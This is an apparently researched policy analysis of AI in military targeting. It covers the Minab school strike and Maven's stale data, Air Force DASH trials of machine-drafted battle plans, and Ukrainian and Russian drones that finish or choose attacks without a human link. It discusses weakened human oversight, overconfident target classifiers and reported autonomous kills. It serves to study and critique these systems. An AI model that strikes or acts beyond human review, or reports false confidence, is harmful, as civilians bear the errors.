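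David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October 2026 that he believed a human made the final decision. He is very likely right, since American procedures require it. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also made the final decision, but they had little information besides the machine's classification.

### The tempo

CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. This is the most specific evidence about why nobody caught the mistake in the final weeks. Defense One (2026) likewise argues, based on the preliminary inquiry, that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate its steps.

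The commanders set their own deadline, since the United States chose when to attack and a building cannot move. Updating the mobile launchers first made sense because they threatened American forces, but the same reasoning suggests that the low-tier targets could have waited a day or a week until someone checked them. Commanders might reply that the opening hours are the best time to hit an enemy who has not yet dispersed. That argument is strong for aircraft and senior officers, but weaker for a building on the edge of a small naval base.

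A basic check would not have taken long. If an analyst needed 15 minutes per target to look at a recent satellite image and search the internet for what stood at the coordinates, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 25 people. Formally updating each entry would take longer, but the quick check would have identified the entries that most needed updating.

More time alone might not have saved the school, however, because a slower review helps only if the reviewer looks at something other than the old entry. Staff had revalidated the site in the years since 2019, when they were not preparing to strike 1,000 targets in a day. US senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary in July why the site had stayed on the list for years after the analyst raised concerns.

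Some checks had also disappeared for reasons unrelated to speed. A strategy launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). The Pentagon also cut an office that had been updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who had worked there, told the Associated Press that people at the office already knew the lists were out of date. An accurate list could have stopped the strike even if the target database stayed wrong, because it would have been a separate source of information about the building.

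Of the three explanations, old data is the best supported as the source of the mistake, and the chosen tempo best explains why commanders acted on it despite the warnings. Automation bias is plausible but unproven. Maven may have contributed more by increasing the number of targets the military could strike. If the military could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day without Maven, as CSIS's tenfold estimate implies, it would presumably have started with the most important ones. An analyst might then have had time to review a low-priority target before it was struck.

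Whether the pace brought enough military benefit to justify such risks is disputed. According to Klare, officials made much the same argument that Admiral Cooper had made in public, that faster decisions leave the enemy less time to react, and they also saw Maven's speed as a way to keep Iran from rebuilding its forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

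### Using AI to check the intelligence

After a notable strike, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that nobody had ordered that review for Minab by early July. His sources said Central Command had also restricted access to the independent inquiry's interviews, which could have helped officers who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. A US official countered that the inquiry replaced the normal review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

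The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a second Bloomberg report from September, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or a civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and requires a stricter review of planned targets before it authorises strikes.

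These changes address the failure in Minab more directly than a faster targeting tool would. A program that compares each target with recent images and public maps gives the reviewer evidence from outside the old database, much as radar could check a satellite warning of a missile launch. The program also makes the comparison even if a tired analyst notices nothing unusual.

Suppose 1 percent of 13,000 targets are wrong, and such a tool flags 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones.

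| | Wrong targets | Correct targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 104 | 644 | 748 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 12,226 | 12,252 |

Only one flag in seven would point to a real mistake, but at 15 minutes each, analysts could investigate all 748 in 187 hours, which is little time for catching 104 wrong targets. The 26 mistakes without a flag would be harder to find than before if reviewers came to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target was sound.

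Someone must also be required to act on the flags. Before the war, two databases already displayed warnings about old data, and commanders bypassed them. Warnings would be harder to bypass under a rule that no strike can go ahead until a named officer has looked at new evidence and cleared the flag. The rule would also slow the campaign, so commanders in a hurry might resist it.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases itself. If an analyst removes a school from today's list but nobody changes its entry in MIDB, the school could return to a later list. The restriction is sensible because a program that rewrote records without approval could introduce mistakes as well as remove them. But it means corrections still depend on the manual work that failed after 2019.

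### Earlier strikes in Syria and Somalia

Maven had influenced lethal decisions long before the Iran war. In October 2019, during the American special forces raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, that the attack killed two farm workers on their way home and tore off the right arm of a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim that they were civilians harmed by the strike, and never released the results of a second review.

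The software had correctly found a vehicle, but a commander in the middle of a raid had little time to determine whether its occupants were fighters. Better image recognition would not have helped with that decision.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where American special forces at Baledogle airbase received Maven's algorithms in December 2017. He found that civilian harm rose as AI was introduced, and he found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This casts doubt on the claim that better detection alone makes strikes safer for civilians.

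It cannot show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes with and without them. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, months before the software arrived, which could have raised civilian deaths whatever technology the military used. For a convincing test, researchers would need the Pentagon to disclose which strikes used Maven, so that they could compare those strikes with others under the same rules, in the same area and against similar targets.

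## US Air Force trials of machine-made battle plans

The US Air Force has published comparisons of battle planning with and without experimental software tools, whereas outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without Maven. The Air Force comparisons come from trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), each held over two weeks in Las Vegas. Software teams write tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, and crews try the tools in a simulated battle. In the third sprint, the best tool drafted plans faster and with fewer errors than people did. The published results do not include the time people needed to judge those plans.

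### The sprints

DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and that each sprint automates one or more of them. MASH is a "multi-decision" sprint that combined the tasks of the first three sprints. Where reports disagree on dates, the table uses the dates in the Air Force's photo captions.

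| Sprint | What the software had to do | Who wrote it | Who tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | Four companies and a military team | US and Canadian crews |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Rank the weapons available to destroy a target | Six companies and a military team | US crews |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | Six companies and a military team | US, Canadian and British crews |
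| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three in sequence | Six companies and a military team | Air Force and Space Force crews |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and draft courses of action | Several companies | A mixed crew led by a member of the Space Force |

Many of the results come from Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer whose job is to present the trials well. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) writes that crews in DASH 1 fought one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The average decision took a seventh of the time with the software, which also generated three times as many valid solutions and made errors about as often as people. Because the crews used the software second, practice could explain part of the gain.

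In DASH 2, when an order to deal with a target appeared, the software ranked the suitable weapons, often with reasons, and a battle manager chose among them. One airman told DefenseScoop that doing this by hand had taken about ten minutes. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software's overall accuracy was similar to people's. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

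Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed 16 minutes for three. He added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that one kind of mistake was to propose an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. A reviewer who did not check the forecast could easily miss this.

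In DASH 3, crews had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software drafted courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The organisers watched for invented facts in the software's output and saw none. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical at first, called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew something to build on.

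For MASH, the Air Force linked tools from different companies. One recommended actions, the next matched weapons to them, and a third added the support each attack would need. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared in July.

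Linking tools can compound their mistakes. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chain is right 91 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, the figure falls to 73 percent. A reviewer who sees only the finished plan may not notice if the first tool wrongly classed an attack as permissible.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a July 2026 scenario in which the rules of engagement changed during the battle, but gives no figures for speed or validity. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems will be harder to score, because a percentage of valid plans means little unless the evaluators agree on what makes a plan valid.

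### What the scores measure

The 97 percent in DASH 3 is one tool's score, and the Air Force gave none for the others. The top score in a test tends to overstate how good the winning tool is. If seven tools each had a 90 percent chance of producing a valid plan, and evaluators judged 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 97 percent by luck alone. The Air Force has not said how many plans it judged, so outsiders cannot tell how much luck contributed. It also compared the best tool with human crews overall, rather than with the best crew.

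The people were at a disadvantage, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Crews and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the people were deliberately put under stress and forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its program, and the one-minute planning time excludes that preparation. The 48 percent therefore comes from people doing an unfamiliar job in a hurry. A real war could put them in the same position, and a tool that stores every missile's range would be most useful then.

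The high score also does not show that developers had fixed the problem with clouds. Henley writes that the simulations in the DASH series could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Evaluators judged the plans after the crews and tools had finished them. A plan can pass such an inspection even if it is not the best available or would fail once an enemy responded.

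Published speed figures for DASH 2 differ widely. Ohlund reported that machines made recommendations 16 times faster. General Claude's figures, 16 minutes versus eight seconds, imply a 120-fold gain, and Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain by counting plans per second. All three could be correct if they measure different things, but the 400-fold figure is the least useful to a commander because it rises with every extra plan, good or bad.

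Another test measured planning teams instead of software and found a much smaller gain. Teams using AI agents finished mission analysis, the stage in which staff work out what an order requires, 36 percent faster than control groups, with work at least as good. The figure comes from *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article promoting an e-book by the software company Scale AI and does not name the organisation that ran the test. A smaller gain is still plausible, because a team has to read, discuss and correct what a program writes.

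### Three hundred solutions to one problem

DASH 2 produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, an average of 300 solutions and three minutes per problem. The table shows how long a decision would take if someone spent two minutes judging each plan. The judging time is invented, but the production times come from the sprint.

| Plans to judge | Time to produce them | Time to judge them | Total |
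|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by people | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 3 by software | Seconds | 6 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| 10 by software | 8 seconds | 20 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| 300 by software | 3 minutes | 10 hours | About 10 hours |

The software saves 16 minutes if it offers three plans, but only two minutes if it offers ten. The saving may be smaller still, because people who have written a plan already know much of what is in it. Comparing plans with each other takes more work than judging each by itself, since three plans make three pairs, ten make 45, and 300 make 44,850.

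Captain Sochia estimated that his team handled five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour during MASH, or roughly ten minutes each. If the tools took about a minute of that, as in DASH 3, people spent most of the remaining time reading, choosing and correcting. This suggests that making the software ten times faster would save the team less than a minute per tasking, though the evidence is limited to one captain's estimate and his team had already had a week to improve.

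No commander would read 300 plans, but the software in DASH 2 ranked its solutions, and a person could look at the top three. The program would in effect have rejected the other 297, so the ranking is a large part of the decision. In *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the Air Force is learning to distinguish a person who helps to create the options from one who makes "some final decisions" after a computer has sorted and prioritised them. He calls the second role "on the loop". In the more common usage, that person is still in the loop, since nothing happens without their approval. Officials therefore need to check which meaning applies when they hear that a system keeps a human "on the loop".

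Reading three plans instead of one gives less protection than it seems to, because all three can share the same error. If 70 percent of plans are valid and errors are independent, all three will be bad less than 3 percent of the time, but a program that ignores clouds may put infrared-guided weapons in every plan. How the plans rank also depends on what the commander wants, and the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes communicating intent to machines as a major scientific hurdle. The Army's researchers let officers draw on a shared map to explain what they mean to COA-GPT, an experimental program that drafts courses of action.

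The machine's most useful suggestions may be the hardest for crews to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH 2 made him consider satellites for jobs he would have given to a reconnaissance aircraft, which could keep the aircraft out of danger. He added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. An operator without that training may not notice when a satellite is the wrong choice. Finding a flaw can be easier than writing a plan, so crews that wrote valid plans only 48 percent of the time might still be good reviewers. The published results do not show whether they were, because they do not include how many bad machine plans the crews caught.

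A simple program could do some of the checking by rejecting any plan that exceeds an aircraft's fuel or uses the wrong sensor for the weather, leaving people to judge risk and purpose. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle network, favours narrow uses in which operators have a good idea of what the answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Unread plans can also be useful later. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks. If one route closes, the crew can switch to another without replanning.

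### The argument for speed

The case for deciding faster usually starts with the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself by working out what its observations mean, decides, and acts. A side that completes the loop faster can change the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that armed forces presume AI will make the loop faster and better. The full argument is that the side that decides faster wins and machines decide faster than people, so commanders should delegate decisions to machines.

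American doctrine holds that faster decisions win. An essay in Small Wars Journal supports this claim with the German defeat of France in 1940, when radio let German tanks, infantry and aircraft coordinate at a pace that French couriers could not match. But the radios only carried messages, and people still made the decisions. The Germans had also rewritten their doctrine, so speed was not the only difference between the armies. Winning a campaign also does not guarantee winning the war, which Germany lost in 1945.

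The value of speed depends on how long the opportunity lasts. In the table below, a mobile launcher stays for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to drive off at any moment, while a building does not move. The planning times and validity rates for people and software come from DASH 3. The last row assumes that ten minutes of checking would raise validity from 97 to 99 percent.

| Method | Valid plan while the launcher is still there | Valid plan for the building |
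|---|---|---|
| People, 19 minutes | 19% | 48% |
| Best software, 1 minute | 92% | 97% |
| Best software and 10 minutes of checking | 57% | 99% |

On these assumptions, checking greatly reduces the chance of hitting the launcher, but it only helps in the case of the building. Including the harm done by a wrong strike, which the table leaves out, would strengthen the case for checking in both columns. Waiting could also lead to deaths if the launcher is about to fire at a city. But a general argument for speed does not justify a hurried strike on a building such as the one in Minab.

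The software in the sprints proposed plans quickly, but people kept the final decision, so the sprints did not show that machines decide faster. Choosing a plan may also not be the slow step. The US military's standard process for planning a day's air operations takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. If software cut one task in that process from 19 minutes to one, the total time would fall by 0.4 percent. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Faster drafting matters more in battle management, where a target may have appeared only minutes earlier, although an aircraft still has to fly to it.

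Even if machines decide faster and faster decisions win, commanders should not necessarily delegate. They could let software draft a plan in one minute and spend some of the 18 minutes saved on checking it. They would have time to do this in an attack whose timing they chose, but not against a missile about to land. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) proposes shifting authority between people and machines as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. People would approve the decisions that commit a country most and supervise the machine elsewhere. This is more careful than delegating everything, but someone has to recognise in time which kind of decision they are facing. For example, a battle manager may see a strike on a radar as routine, while the country that owns the radar may see it as the start of a nuclear attack.

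### When both sides are fast

Boyd's reasoning concerns an advantage over an opponent, which disappears if both sides speed up equally. Both sides then just have less time between moves. Suppose each move in a crisis takes 30 minutes and a president needs an hour to learn what has happened, consult advisers and call the other leader. Two moves pass in that hour. If each move takes one minute, 60 pass, and the leaders may be discussing a situation that no longer exists.

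Annett, who favours using AI to gain speed, acknowledges that it can "compress opportunities for political intervention" and that the risk of escalation remains. She recommends measuring military power partly by how well a force can control escalation. The published sprint results contain no such measure.

To win a fight in Boyd's way, a commander wants the enemy to be confused and late, but to keep the fight from escalating, the same commander wants the enemy to understand that a strike was limited and to have time to choose a mild response. Each side may still prefer to speed up, because slowing down alone could mean losing the battle. An agreement to slow down together would be hard to verify, since planning software is easier to hide than missiles.

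Faster planning does not have to lead to faster attacks. Software could also find an option that tired staff had overlooked, such as a way to withdraw or protect a base, and give leaders more time to consider it. This depends on what commanders ask for and whether they use the saved time to think. The sprints rewarded speed and the number of valid options, so they offer little evidence about whether commanders would show restraint.

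### Target options within seconds

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, software for commands including those responsible for the Pacific and Europe. Its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", which would make it decision support. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, Tucker (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

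The tools in the DASH sprints answered problems that the organisers had set, whereas a program that scans continuously also influences which problems reach a commander and when. It cannot present everything it reads, so officers risk errors of omission if it leaves out an important development. New options can also arrive while an officer is still considering the last ones. If the program offers one every two minutes and a proper review takes ten minutes, five reviewers must work constantly to keep up. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

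### Ammunition and air schedules

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the armed forces should use AI for much more than targeting. They propose using it to plan ammunition deliveries for Army artillery, because Maven has made artillery faster and units will run out of shells sooner unless resupply speeds up too. A tool could warn which units will run short and suggest how to supply them. They also propose using AI throughout the 72-hour air planning process, so that planning takes fewer people and aircraft can respond sooner to new needs.

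Neither tool exists as they describe it. They see data, not software, as the main obstacle, because individual units keep much of what a program would need in slides and spreadsheets of their own design. The best tool in DASH 3 did well only after its makers had put its data in order. They also recommend trying such tools in command centres during real operations. Something similar happened during the Iran war, when technical experts worked beside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

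Supply planning is a good place to learn how far to trust a program because its mistakes come to light. A battery that receives the wrong shells will report it, and a later delivery can often correct the mistake, although a battery under attack may not be able to wait. The staff can count the program's errors and compare them with their own.

Air planning includes nominating targets and choosing weapons for them, so it is closer to targeting than the proposal's title, *Beyond Targeting*, suggests. A shorter process could also leave too little time for safeguards. If planners cut the process from 72 hours to 12, they would have to fit the usual final recheck of planned targets into a few hours or complete it before a target enters the schedule.

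## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack unaided

Unlike the software in the Air Force trials, which proposed plans for people to choose among, many drones in the war in Ukraine finish an attack by themselves after a pilot chooses the target. The main reason is jamming rather than speed. Both armies jam radio signals, so a pilot may lose contact with a drone shortly before it arrives. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, who said of his attack on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it".

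### Marking a target and letting go

Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Terminal guidance software flies the last part of the flight to the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone by its Ukrainian maker, The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road and selected it as the target. A red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone's computer kept correcting its course until it reached the car.

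The Fourth Law's software flies the drone for about the last 500 metres. Velhan notes in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that hills can also block the signal at that stage. Some other systems take over only when the link fails. TAF Drones, another Ukrainian manufacturer, told customers that its module then takes control and strikes "Alone. Without you", according to Kyiv Post.

Simple versions of the software follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle that drives into shadow. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, The Fourth Law's version recognises the vehicle itself and can keep tracking it through shadows and tree cover.

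A few drones also search for targets themselves. The table compares the two kinds on the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated separately.

| Function | Terminal guidance | Drone that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The pilot steers the camera | The drone scans a place that people chose |
| Analysing it | The pilot identifies the target, sometimes with software's help | Software identifies the target |
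| Selecting a decision | The pilot marks one object | Software picks an object of a type it has learned to attack |
| Acting | Software flies the last stretch and strikes | Software flies and strikes |

With terminal guidance, a person selects the target with little automation, and the drone then carries out the attack with a high level of automation. That level depends on whether the enemy jams the link. While the link works, the pilot can presumably take back control, which resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale. If jamming cuts the link mid-flight, the drone can neither receive a veto nor report what it did, so the action moves close to level 10. US policy would class a drone that only pursues a target chosen by its operator as semi-autonomous.

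### Hit rates, cost and numbers

Published hit rates are impressive, but two of the three sets below come from the company that sells the equipment. The second set appears in DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) and the third in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

| Who reports it | Without the software | With it |
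|---|---|---|
| Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, on one brigade's preliminary results | 20% | 80% |
| The Fourth Law, on its module in general | Not given | 2 to 5 times as many successful missions |
| CSIS, on autonomous navigation | 10–20% | 70–80% |

A brigade may give new modules to its best pilots or use them on easier targets, which would exaggerate the gain. Bohdan, a drone pilot whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

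The software is cheap enough to pay for itself even if its makers greatly exaggerate how well it works. The Fourth Law's module costs about $70 and adds 10 to 20 percent to the price of a drone. If a drone costs $400 and hits its target 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $2,000 in drones. With the module, a hit costs about $590 if the rate rises to 80 percent, and the army saves money at any rate above 23.5 percent. These figures don't measure whether the pilot marked the right target.

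Nobody has published a full count of the drones that carry such software. Pavlov and Hunder reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had dozens of systems, some of them installed in thousands of drones. That was a small share, since Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting spread widely on short-range FPV drones from 2025, and in 2026 on larger "middle-strike" drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

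### Why some developers keep the pilot

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, says automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). His company requires an operator to command each strike, to protect civilians. He thinks automatic targeting works in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open.

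Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports similar doubts from more than a dozen interviews. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could see. Russia has put tyres and new coats of paint on its aircraft, which may confuse software that has learned what a normal aircraft looks like.

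A drone that misidentifies its target can kill the wrong people, which is worse than wasting a drone by missing a hidden tank. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent around October 2025 that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. One reason is that most of Ukraine's video comes from cheap analogue cameras. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving cars without making one that people could fully trust.

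A program's confidence rating is a poor safeguard. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. But Livingstone recounts that an experimental US Air Force program reported 90 percent confidence when it was right only about 25 percent of the time. A drone set to attack whenever its confidence passes 80 percent would have acted on that program's results.

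### Drones that choose for themselves

Other developers are going ahead. Terminal guidance is useful when a drone loses its radio link, but an army short of soldiers also has a reason to automate the search. At 140 kilometres an hour, a ten-kilometre flight takes more than four minutes and the last 500 metres take 13 seconds, so handing over control at that point saves the pilot about 5 percent of the flight time. For one operator to run many attacks at once, the drones have to find targets too.

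Ukraine's official position is that a person must make every decision to strike. However, its defence ministry said in June 2026 that its mid-range drones can recognise an air defence launcher or radar and designate it automatically, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). The ministry also says the drones can tell real equipment from decoys, which is more than many developers claim. Automatic designation could be consistent with the official position if a person first sends the drone after a particular launcher, but if a person only sends it to an area, the software makes the final choice.

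Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses targets with no radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

In an earlier test, in about mid-2024, ten drones reportedly cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of Aero Center, which was not involved in the test, and Ukraine has not confirmed it. There was no video feed, so nobody could have seen whether a soldier was trying to surrender. Pilots found the dead afterwards with other drones, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to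 kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian experts think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and then search for an object it was trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drone was one of about six that flew together without transmitting any radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks contained cameras and Nvidia minicomputers but no antennas for contact with an operator.

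The evidence comes from one side of the war, though reporters photographed the computers in two other drones and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Someone had sent the drone, which carried an explosive, to a place where civilians buy fuel. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building and never reached its target, so the deaths do not show that it mistook people for tanks.

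### How long does a decision last?

Suppose a pilot marks a lorry thirty seconds before impact and the link fails a second later. Did a person decide on the attack?

A gun crew cannot call back a shell either, and a shell fired at a distant target can be in the air for more than thirty seconds. Few people would deny that the crew decided to fire it. Azhnyuk says his drones are no more likely to rebel than a warehouse of artillery shells.

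Unlike a shell, a guided drone follows its target when it moves. If a lorry drives away, a shell fired at it lands in an empty field, but a drone follows the lorry, perhaps into a village. Guidance therefore makes the attack more likely to hit what the pilot chose, but the attack may happen somewhere the pilot never looked.

The pilot made two judgments, and they don't last equally long. One was that the lorry was a military target, which will usually still be true in a minute or an hour, unless its crew surrenders or starts carrying wounded people. The other was that nobody else was too close to it, which may be false within seconds. For a target that stays where it is, a simple formula gives the area that the pilot must have found clear:

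radius to check = danger radius + speed of a passer-by × flight time

The table assumes that the explosion endangers people within 10 metres, that people walk at 1.4 metres a second and that cars travel at 50 kilometres an hour. The drone flies at 140 kilometres an hour, the top speed of one light FPV drone in a Kyiv Independent catalogue.

| Distance at lock-on | Who reports it | Flight time | Radius clear of walkers | Radius clear of cars |
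|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | CSIS, earlier systems | 8 seconds | 21 m | 120 m |
| 500 m | The Fourth Law | 13 seconds | 28 m | 190 m |
| 1 km | CSIS, newer systems | 26 seconds | 46 m | 370 m |
| 2 km | CSIS, at best | 51 seconds | 82 m | 720 m |
| 3 km | Mex, the pilot (2–3 km) | 77 seconds | 120 m | 1.1 km |
| 100 km | Kyiv Independent, on what a method still in testing could allow | 43 minutes | 3.6 km | 36 km |

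In thirty seconds, the drone flies about 1.2 kilometres, and people within 52 metres of the target on foot, or 430 metres by car, could reach it. On a track through abandoned fields, a pilot can reasonably know that no civilian is that close, so the pilot's decision still covers everything the drone is likely to hit. On a town's main street, the decision covers the lorry but not a family that comes round the corner ten seconds after the link fails, and even eight seconds may be too long there.

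Distance also makes the pilot's first judgment less reliable. A vehicle two kilometres away is a quarter as wide on the screen as one at 500 metres, so the pilot sees less detail when deciding whether it is a military lorry or a farmer's. As terminal guidance spreads from the front to supply roads far behind it, drones will more often attack where civilians also drive.

The operator's decision can also suddenly stop applying, even on a short flight. If the marked lorry passes under trees and a similar one comes out, software that recognises lorries may lock on to the second, which nobody chose. Mex said that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that it adjusts to a car if he sets a point during the approach. This corrects imprecise aim, but if two cars are close together, the software may select which one to hit. Developers could make the drone abort whenever it loses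 the marked object, but it would then also miss many correct targets, and the ability to find a target again is much of what they are selling.

After watching a test at a training field, the Kyiv Independent wrote that a new method could make lock-on possible at 100 kilometres, though no one has reported a lock-on at that distance. In the test, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the same car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. People had chosen the car, but in a war they could not know who would be in it or beside it after a 100-kilometre flight. If the car had left and a similar one had parked there, the drone might attack that one instead.

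When a drone searches for its own target, the operator chooses only a place and a type of target. That choice can still be sound if the place contains only enemy soldiers and the flight ends before that changes. At the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, the delay after that choice hardly matters, because civilians were in danger there from the moment the operator chose the place.

ARI, an American policy group, calls lost communications the strongest case for autonomy but also the riskiest, since nobody can recall the weapon. It proposes that US law give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. That would help prevent hurried decisions, but it would not stop a drone from acting on an outdated one. To prevent that, the drone could abort if it had not struck within, say, 15 seconds of lock-on, or if the target had left an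 area that the pilot had checked. It could apply both rules without a radio link, using an onboard clock and camera.

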